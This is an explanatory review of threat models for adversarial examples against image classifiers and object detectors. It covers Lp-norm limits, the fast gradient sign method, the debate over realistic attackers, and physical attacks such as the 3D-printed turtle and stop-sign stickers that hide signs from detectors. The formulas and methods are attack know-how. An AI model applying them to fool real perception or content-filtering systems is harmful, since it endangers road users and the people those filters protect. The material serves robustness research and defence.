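# Threat models for adversarial examples: small-norm limits, physical attacks and real attackers

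## What is an adversarial example, and what does a threat model specify?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The model might be a spam filter, a malware detector, the face recognition on a phone or an image classifier, which gives each picture a label such as "panda". The attacker supplies only the input and does not change the trained model, unlike in poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training.

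This broad definition comes from the OpenAI blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues adopted it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). To them, the important fact is that an attacker supplied the input, which need not resemble any other input. Both a rubber mask and a spam email full of deliberate misspellings count.

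Much of the research literature uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker slightly changes an input that the model handles correctly, and the model gets the changed version wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines the new input as one that lies within a small distance ε (epsilon) of the original but receives a different label from the model.

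Both definitions are in official use. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample", which implies an original to modify. European law uses the broad sense. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" among the threats to high-risk systems, without mentioning their size or origin. The Act will apply only in part until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The choice of definition matters because a model can withstand every small change to a photograph and still fail on a picture that the attacker drew from scratch.

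*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for images with barely perceptible changes, and showed altered pictures that a leading classifier of the day all labelled "ostrich". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) kept the small change in its definition and added a fast way to compute it. Attacks on spam filters are older. Vassilev and colleagues date the first demonstrations against simple linear filters to 2004.

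### Measuring a perturbation

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each running here from 0 to 1. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The perturbation, written δ, is the list of changes that the attacker adds to the starting image x, so that the model receives x + δ. An Lp norm reduces this long list to a single size. Three versions are common:

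- L∞ is the largest change to any one value.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- L0 is the number of values that change at all. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)

Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attacker moves every value in the picture up or down by 8, the L∞ size of the change is 8/255, or about 0.031. The L2 size is 8/255 times the square root of 150,528, or about 12.2. The L0 size is 150,528, because every value changes.

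Now suppose that the attacker instead turns a 7 × 7 square of black pixels white and leaves the rest of the image alone. Only 147 values change, each by the full range of 1. The L2 size is 12.1, almost the same as before, but the L∞ size is now 1, the largest possible. Anyone can see the white square, whereas the earlier change to every value would look like faint grain at most. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept most of its experiments to changes of 16 steps or fewer because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. A tight L∞ limit permits the grain but forbids the square, a tight L0 limit does the opposite, and an L2 limit hardly distinguishes between the two.

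### The standard rules and the fast method

With a norm and a limit in hand, researchers can set up a game. Chance picks an image that the model classifies correctly. The attacker may add any perturbation whose size is at most ε, and wins if the model then gets the image wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call these the standard rules, and found them, stated or implied, in well over fifty papers on defences. As an optimisation problem the attacker's task is:

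choose δ to maximise Loss(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, and the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For most classifiers, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

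Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation, in L2, that would produce it, which took a slow numerical search for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the size in advance and found a one-step shortcut, the fast gradient sign method, or "fast method":

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ Loss(x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each value in the image increases. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. The attacker uses only its signs, raising each image value by ε where the gradient is positive and lowering it by ε where the gradient is negative. No value moves by more than ε, so the change stays within the L∞ limit. Finally, the attacker clips any value that has left the valid range.

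Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of such a crude step to the number of dimensions. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 150,528 values by a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, all the changes push the total the same way, shifting it by about 47. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.12. With a larger image, the deliberate shift would be larger, but its L∞ size would still be 0.031. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for this explanation to apply, partly because designers favour near-linear components, which are easier to train.

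Their results fit the argument. In the field's best-known picture, a perturbation with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed a classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", with high confidence. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the fast method with ε = 0.25 made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. A change of that size is a quarter of the full pixel range and is quite visible, though people can still read the digits.

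An attacker can usually do better by taking more than one step. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the one-step method with steps of 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that no pixel value differed from the original by more than ε. Their formula for the number of steps gives ten when ε = 8. Across 50,000 photographs, the one-step method roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3, an image classifier, even at the smallest ε they tried. At moderate values of ε, the repeated version caused more errors than the one-step method.

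The usual score in this game is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Gilmer and colleagues write down its complement, the error rate

E[ 1( f(x + δ_adv) ≠ y ) ]

which is the average, over random test inputs, of a counter that reads 1 when the model f is wrong and 0 when it is right. Robust accuracy is one minus this. The MNIST network above, with its error rate of 89.4%, had a robust accuracy of 10.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained such a network partly on adversarial examples, a defence that they called adversarial training, and the error fell to 17.9%, for a robust accuracy of 82.1%.

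Those figures hold for one attack at one ε. Finding the worst possible perturbation is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use the worst one their attack can find. A better attack can only lower the measured accuracy, so published robust accuracy is an upper bound, sometimes a loose one. Gilmer and colleagues count three papers by 2018 that together showed 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported.

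### What a threat model has to state

The limit ε sets only how far the attacker may change an image. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do, including any such limit.

A threat model first specifies the attacker's goal, which is either one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the targeted problem as finding, for a given image and any label the attacker chooses, a similar image that the model assigns to that label. The distinction matters most when there are many labels. Kurakin and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack on a large set of categories may only swap one breed of sled dog for another, so they also aimed at the label the model considered least likely, which turns a dog into an aeroplane. A person trying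 to pass a face-recognition gate as a particular employee needs a targeted attack, but an untargeted attack is enough for a pirate who wants a copyright filter to miss a film.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute its gradient, as the fast method requires. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. The details of that access matter, because some services return a confidence score for each label and others return only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Even that may be too many for some systems. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban a user at the first attempt to upload a forbidden picture. An attacker who cannot query the model can still design the input on a substitute model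 and hope that it also fools the real one. White-box tests are useful to defenders as a worst case, even where no outsider would have such access.

A threat model must also specify how the starting input is chosen, if there is one. Under the standard rules it is drawn at random, but real attackers often choose their own. Research on spam has long distinguished spammers who must get one specific message through the filter from those who are content to get any message through. The second group has a far easier job, because they can replace any message the filter blocks with a different one.

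The order in which the attacker and defender move is easy to overlook. If the attacker chooses a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. If the defender commits first, the model must withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, including ones that exploit its gradient. Many papers leave the order unclear, but Gilmer and colleagues take the standard rules to mean that the defender goes first. Spam filtering is a repeated game in which each side adapts to the other's last move.

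### Five action spaces

What remains is the action space, the set of inputs that the attacker is able or allowed to submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no human could detect | A photograph that looks identical before and after; they found no convincing real case |
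| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a human would take for a real input | A banned visitor in disguise, walking past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or does the required job | A spam email that still delivers its advertisement |
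| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The two categories with "content" in their names are easy to confuse. The pirate has to show a specific boxing match, so there is an original to preserve, while the spammer can write a new email from scratch as long as it sells the product. Malware belongs with spam because its author can rewrite the program in any way that keeps it working, and human perception is irrelevant.

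How freely an attacker can change an input depends largely on who will see or hear it. Viewers of the pirated match want the attack to succeed and will tolerate a crude crop or an added border. The guards at the entrance want to stop the attacker, so the disguise has to look like an ordinary face. Without the guards, the same attack would be unconstrained. Gilmer and colleagues raise the same issue with voice assistants, where an attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement. The sound has to seem innocent only if somebody is in the room to hear it, and disguising the command achieves little if the device confirms the order aloud.

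Physical limits constrain the attacker separately. The thief with the phone may present any face, but must make it from real materials and hold it in front of a real camera.

The standard rules do not exactly match any of the five. They are closest to the indistinguishable perturbation, with the Lp norm used to approximate whether a person would notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues reject both that approximation and the idea that attackers need their changes to go unnoticed.

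## Does a limit on perturbation size describe a real attacker?

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a limit on perturbation size does not describe a real attacker. They looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack, and where the attack would fail unless the altered input looked identical to the original, but found none. Going unnoticed often helps attackers, because they can deny the attack more easily and repeat it for longer. But an attacker who cannot find an invisible change that works can use a visible one or start from a different input. The standard rules forbid both, because the starting image is chosen at random and the change cannot be larger than ε.

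Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches rather than a full security analysis, and an unsuccessful search proves little by itself. Their case rests more on the attacks that defence papers had described to justify the standard rules. For each one, they asked what a person with that goal would actually do.

### Easier ways to cheat

A popular example was a stop sign altered to make self-driving cars crash. Researchers had fooled image classifiers by putting stickers on stop signs, but the stickers were easy to see. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and people wear T-shirts with road signs on them, so self-driving cars already need controls that can handle sign detector failures.

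In another story, a driver subtly alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it but the police don't notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a misread plate would only send the photograph to a human reviewer. Fake mud, or a spray that makes the plate overexpose in photographs, would defeat the reviewer too. A forger who tricks a cash machine into reading a larger amount on a cheque has the same problem once a bank teller looks at the image. An intruder who has to pass both a face-recognition gate and a guard would do better with a good prosthetic disguise than with patterned glasses that fool only the gate.

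In the attacks that Gilmer and colleagues did find in use, the attackers have no interest in how far their input is from some original. Some spammers put the advertisement in an image they compose from scratch. Malware authors encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the routine that decrypts it. They have no reason to do what two defence papers assumed, which is to take a random malicious program and change as few of its features as possible. People who restream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen.

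### What a norm measures and what people see

Even if some attacker did need to go unnoticed, an Lp norm would be a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel. Take a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, black on the left and white on the right, with a single vertical edge between them. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, one column of 224 pixels turns from black to white. With three values per pixel, that makes 672 values, each changing by the full range of 1:

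L∞ = 1

L2 = √672 ≈ 25.9

Under the usual limit of 8/255, these sizes can be at most 0.031 and 12.2. The shifted picture exceeds both limits, though hardly anyone would see the difference. Its L0 size is small, at less than half a percent of the values, but only because the picture is so plain. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two small photographs that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted, and found that at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed. A classifier mistook the dog in one for a cat and the horse in the other for a truck. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that models trained against L∞ perturbations still fail on small rotations and shifts.

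A norm limit can also be too loose, allowing changes that people notice. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a model, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount with the aim of fooling people as well. The table gives the share of correct answers.

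| Norm and size of change | Images | Unaltered | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These limits were generous, since an L∞ size of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it might be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. Still, changes of the same size can leave a digit perfectly readable or turn it into another digit.

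Much of the norms' popularity seems to come from habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

### Small changes that alter the right answer

The standard rules treat every image within ε of a 3 as a 3. If some of those images are not 3s, a model that gives the same answer everywhere within the limit will sometimes be wrong because of its robustness.

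Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on MNIST, the one dataset where researchers thought the small-norm problem was nearly solved. Their program takes a digit, say an 8, and searches the training images for a different digit that closely matches it after a slight rotation, shift or similar adjustment. It then alters the 8 to look more like that digit. Forty people labelled the results. The alteration changed the digit people saw in 55% of cases under L0, with an average of about 26 pixels changed, and in 21% of cases under an L∞ limit of 0.3.

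A follow-up, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), used the method against a defence with a mathematical proof. For 87% of the test digits, the proof guaranteed that the model would give the original label to every image within an L∞ distance of 0.4. On 100 altered digits within that distance, the model kept the original label 96% of the time. But people saw a different digit in many of the images, and the model agreed with them only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%, about what guessing would achieve. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images in which people saw a different digit.

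Hardening made networks agree with people less often on the L0 alterations that had changed people's answers. An ordinary network agreed 80% of the time, while the five hardened models agreed between 27% and 58% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect measure of distance to replace the norm is as hard as the original classification task. If some distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

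### Attackers who ignore the limit

In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. This takes 100 attempts on average if the model errs on 1% of random inputs, and about 17 if it errs on 6%. Many of the defences they reviewed raised the error rate on ordinary images, which made the models easier to beat in this way. They also found real examples of this attack, in which Twitter users fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a picture shows a hot dog, with images such as a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

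They also tested how a leading defence would cope with an attacker who had to preserve an image's content but did not care whether the changes were noticeable. Their example was someone posting intimate pictures of a person without consent, who has to get past a filter while keeping the victim recognisable. They used handwritten digits in place of such pictures. The defence, an MNIST model by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, had withstood every attempt to break it at an L∞ limit of 0.3.

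Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change only the background of a digit image, by any amount. They defined the background as every pixel more than two steps from the digit's bright strokes. The digits stayed readable, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, required no knowledge of the model and caused an error after a median of six queries. These changes are large in every norm. A limit loose enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, so further progress under the standard rules would be unlikely to stop such attacks.

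Gilmer and colleagues recommend that security research start from a real system and, ideally, from attacks that people have already made on it. They cite as a good example a spam filter that other researchers built to withstand deliberate misspellings. The filter could not stop every possible spam email, but it dealt with what spammers were doing at the time. For attackers who must preserve content, Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing a defence on whole families of changes that were not included in its training. They add that the best fix may be outside the model, such as having a voice assistant confirm orders aloud.

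*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on perturbation size. Attackers may submit any picture that the human judges all label a bird or all label a bicycle. The model may abstain when unsure, but it must answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. A single confident mistake breaks the defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days wins the main prize. The drawback is that people have to check the attackers' pictures.

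### The case for small-norm research

Ian Goodfellow, who co-invented the fast method and co-wrote Gilmer and colleagues' paper, disagrees with part of it in a separate section of the paper. His co-authors argue that a model that errs on more of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that for security, the volume of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. For any one image, the fast method produces a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. That point has no volume, but anyone with the gradient can compute it, and an undefended model will very probably get it wrong. Attackers have no such method for finding errors in a test set, although they can submit an error repeatedly once they have found it.

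Goodfellow would settle the trade-off by estimating how often attackers turn up. If they supply a share p of all inputs, then

expected error = (1 − p) × error on ordinary inputs + p × error under attack

For one defence of the time, the break-even point was 7.1%. If attackers were rarer than that, the undefended model made fewer mistakes overall. The calculation is of limited use because it assumes that attackers keep to the norm limit. Spammers, for example, send well over 7.1% of the email that a spam filter processes, but they don't keep to that limit.

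Another defence of the norm limit is that it was only meant as an exercise. If every image close enough to a labelled 7 counts as a 7, a computer can score any number of attacks without a person checking them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and the other inventors of the fast method intended a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. That had not happened so far, and the best defences trained directly for the norm they were tested on. Their robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack.

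*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons to study adversarial robustness that apply even without a real attacker. One is worst-case testing. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A deliberate search may find one, and if even a strong attack does not, accidents are unlikely to cause one either. Another reason is that perturbations that reduce a model to guessing have little effect on people, which suggests that people and models make decisions in fundamentally different ways.

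Carlini and colleagues call the small-norm threat model "highly limited", but maintain that a model which fails within the limit will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This is convincing for an attacker who can upload any file, since they could always choose the small change. It is less obvious for an attacker who has to work through a camera and cannot set individual pixels. The argument fails when ε is large enough to change the true label, because a model that changes its answer may then be right. Nicholas Carlini also co-wrote both MNIST studies that demonstrated this problem, and the first still calls norm robustness a useful benchmark task.

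Catherine Olsson, one of the designers of the bird-or-bicycle contest, distinguishes between an unsolved research problem and a real-world threat, and finds that journalists and policy people often miss the difference. Carlini makes a similar point in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, about a picture of a cat that a model classifies as guacamole. He says nobody is going to attack anything that way, but that the ease of the trick reveals something fundamental about the models. Gilmer and colleagues accept this kind of reason for studying adversarial examples, but they object to papers that promise security and suggest presenting the same work as a contribution to machine learning.

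### Where the toy problem stands

Robustness to small perturbations remains an open research problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set a record on CIFAR-10 with a robust accuracy of 73.71% at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Their model trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%, while the best ordinary models were close to 100%. From hundreds of training runs, they projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with larger models and more data. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

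To find out why the curve flattened at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, label the 2,629 attacked pictures that had beaten their classifier. They judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of the 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, often because the picture had come to show something else. Without the 727 images, the classifier's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. Average human accuracy over the whole attacked test set was 90.46%, assuming that people would get right every image that the classifier did. Three colleagues are a very small panel, but their score is close to the projected plateau. It also suggests that attacks can change what a picture shows even under tighter limits than the loose ones used on MNIST. At the most common setting for CIFAR-10,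 a classifier could get a perfect score only by giving the original label to some pictures that no longer clearly show the original object.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) investigated why the problem is so hard to solve. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of any one class vary in only 10 to 20. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every picture, so a picture of a dog is never far from an image that the network classifies as a cat. In a simplified geometric model,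 the average squared distance from a random image to such a region drops from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

If this explanation is right, networks with smaller regions should be harder to fool. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks, but the correlation does not show that shrinking the regions would remove the weakness. Even the most robust of these networks had regions far larger than those of human concepts.

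Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also describe small-norm robustness as "largely unsolved", and think the field has since taken on a harder problem. Attacks on language models usually have no size limit, because the attacker may type anything. This brings the research closer to the unconstrained attackers that Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study, but it makes progress difficult to measure. "Harmful" output has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge it, and attackers may be able to fool that model too. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Rando and colleagues regard robustness within a norm limit as necessary but not sufficient for a secure image classifier. The limit did allow research groups to test their defences on the same problem and compare scores.

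## Do attacks survive printing, cameras and changing viewpoints?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers fed altered image files straight to the model. When the model gets its images from a camera, an attacker controls only what is in front of the lens. Printing shifts the colours, the lens blurs fine detail, and the picture changes whenever the camera moves. Researchers began testing attacks under these conditions in 2016. Many attacks survived, but those that had to work from a wider range of viewpoints needed more visible changes.

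### Printed pictures and a phone camera

In the first of these tests, Kurakin and colleagues did not adjust their adversarial examples for the camera. They designed the examples for Inception v3 with full knowledge of the model, printed them next to the clean originals on an office printer, and photographed the sheets with a hand-held phone. They used ordinary indoor light and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page. Codes in the corners of each sheet let a program find, straighten and crop the pictures.

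Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. With the one-step fast method at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, Inception v3 correctly classified 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images, compared with 79.8% of the photographed clean ones. Its accuracy on the adversarial images before printing was 36.3%, so printing and photographing them hardly weakened the attack.

To separate the camera's effect from the model's ordinary mistakes, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that the camera undoes:

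destruction rate = (images right when clean, wrong after the attack, right again in the photo) ÷ (images right when clean, wrong after the attack)

At ε = 16, printing and photographing the images undid 12.5% of attacks made with the fast method and 72.2% of those made with the least-likely-class method, which takes many small steps towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. The second method was much stronger on image files, where it cut accuracy to 1%, but accuracy recovered to 60% on photographs. The fast method moves nearly every value by the full ε, whereas the repeated steps produce a finer pattern that depends on exact combinations of pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues also applied distortions one at a time by computer. Changes in brightness and contrast undid few attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80–90% of those made in repeated steps.

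An attacker could print only images that already fool the model with high confidence. This selection lowered the fast method's destruction rate to 5.1% but raised the iterative method's to 87.5%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative method often reaches high confidence through subtle adjustments that a photograph wipes out.

### Designing for many views

A camera on a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this variation would defeat the attacks of the time. They printed clean and altered stop signs on A4 paper and tested them on YOLO, a detector that locates and labels objects in a scene. From half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered in repeated steps. From a metre and a half, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27%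 of the altered ones.

The longer-distance comparison is weak because the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs. But when Lu and colleagues drove towards larger printed signs, the detector rarely mislabelled the altered ones. They pointed out that a car could take a majority vote over many video frames, so an attack that works only at one distance would do little harm. They left open whether an attack could work under most viewing conditions.

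Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed how to do it. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), designs the adversarial example x′ for a whole range of views at once. The attacker chooses a set T of transformations t, such as rotating, resizing or darkening the picture, and solves:

choose x′ to maximise E over t in T of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

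The first term rises with the model's confidence in the chosen wrong label. The second penalises the colour difference from the original, measured in LAB, a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people see. λ sets the weight of this penalty, so a larger λ favours subtler changes.

Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so at each step the program draws a batch of random views, computes the gradient for each and moves x′ in the average direction. Over many steps, x′ accumulates changes that help from most angles, since those that help from only one tend to cancel out.

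To attack a solid object, the attacker adjusts the coloured pattern on its surface, using 3D graphics software to draw the object in each pose. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, every pixel in the drawing is a weighted sum of values from the surface pattern plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. For objects they intended to print, Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise, lighting from half to double the normal brightness, and printing errors that made red, green or blue too strong or too weak. The attacker therefore doesn't need an exact model of the printer or the room, as long as the real conditions resemble some of the simulated ones.

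Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 flat adversarial images, each under 1,000 random transformations, and Inception v3 gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time. For 200 simulated adversarial objects, the rate was 83.4%. The team then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints.

| Printed object | Chosen wrong label | Other wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
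| Turtle, to pass as a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, to pass as an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had correctly identified unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Athalye and colleagues made their turtle from scratch. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered an object that already existed, a full-size stop sign, so that a classifier would read it as a 45 mph speed limit. They solved:

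choose δ to minimise λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E over i of [ Loss(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), target label) ]

M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that confines the perturbation to certain parts of the sign. To choose those parts, the researchers first allowed changes anywhere on the sign, with a penalty that favoured a few concentrated ones, and looked at where they gathered. In those places they then used only black and white blocks, which passers-by might take for graffiti.

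The non-printability score (NPS) keeps the colours within the printer's range. For each colour in the perturbation, the program multiplies together the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can produce. The product is zero if the colour matches any of them and grows as the colour moves away from them all.

The last term averages over many views, as in EOT, but here the images xᵢ include real photographs of a stop sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light, along with computer-altered versions. Tᵢ rotates and resizes the stickers to fit each image. Eykholt and colleagues used both real and altered images because simulation alone can miss physical effects.

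In the lab, the stickers made the classifier label the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 camera positions, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. Some margins were thin, though, and in one position the classifier gave that label a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%. The team also filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames checked.

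The attack was white-box, and the researchers had trained the classifier themselves. It distinguished 17 kinds of American road sign and misclassified 9% of its ordinary test images. They cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame in the same way each time. With looser, partly random crops, the success rate fell to about 70%. A sticker they put on a microwave oven also made Inception v3, a publicly available model, classify the oven as a phone in nine out of ten photographs.

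### The dispute over detectors

The main dispute was over the hand-cropping. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos of Eykholt's signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as the ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues argued that a car needs a detector, not a classifier for neatly cropped signs. A detector must find the sign in a wide scene and draw a box around it. The box rarely fits exactly, so the stickers appear at varying sizes and positions inside it, and the detector can also use the surroundings. Cropping tightly and shrinking the result to 32 × 32 pixels removes most of the effects of distance and angle that the experiment was meant to test. They said that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, but they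 did not claim that detectors were immune.

Two months later, three of the same four researchers published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). A tiny change was enough to fool Faster R-CNN on a single image, but a pattern that worked throughout a video of an approaching sign had to be large and obvious. They printed three such patterns, stuck them on a real stop sign and drove past. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the most extreme pattern in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for a smaller ordinary sign nearby. One of the milder patterns had no effect, and patterns confined to a small area of the sign mostly failed.

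In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected that this extreme sign had blended into its background, so even people would have had trouble seeing it. Faster R-CNN proposes many overlapping regions of a picture and classifies each one, so they adapted EOT to attack all the regions together. They altered only the red part of the sign and left the white lettering readable. In a parking lot, they put the altered sign next to an ordinary one and drove towards both at 5 to 15 mph. In one run of 405 frames, the detector recognised the ordinary sign every time and the altered sign once. It labelled the altered sign a person in 190 frames and detected nothing there in the other 214.

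In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) built a hiding attack, which makes a detector miss a real object. They attacked YOLO v2, which considers 1,805 possible boxes in each picture. The attack repeatedly lowers the highest stop-sign probability among these boxes until none reaches the detection threshold. Outdoors, a poster covering the whole sign hid it in 72.5% of video frames, and a pair of stickers did so in 63.5%. The team also had some early success with an appearing attack, in which stickers made the detector report a stop sign that was not there.

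These results showed that a physical object can fool a detector, but they provide less evidence about what an attacker can do without access to the model. The poster designed for YOLO v2 also fooled Faster R-CNN, but outdoors it did so in only 40.2% of frames. Chen and colleagues tried their signs on eight other detectors, and six of the detectors still found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the version designed to produce any wrong answer. Chen and colleagues add that many real systems probably don't use an off-the-shelf detector like the one they attacked.

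### How visible the change has to be

Athalye and colleagues state as a general rule that an attack needs a larger perturbation to survive a wider range of conditions. In their experiments, attacks on simulated objects had to work from every side, and their average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times larger than for attacks on flat images turned by at most 22.5 degrees.

In Chen and colleagues' indoor photographs, a conspicuously altered sign passed as a person 87% of the time and a fainter version 13% of the time. They left the faint signs out of their driving results. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), attacks on road signs are so noticeable because the changes must be large enough for the camera to capture and because signs have plain, uniform surfaces. When Eykholt's group moved on to detectors, it dropped the norm penalty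 on the stickers and required only that the pattern be smooth. If a change can be this visible, the attacker could just as well cover the sign with a bag, as Gilmer and colleagues suggested.

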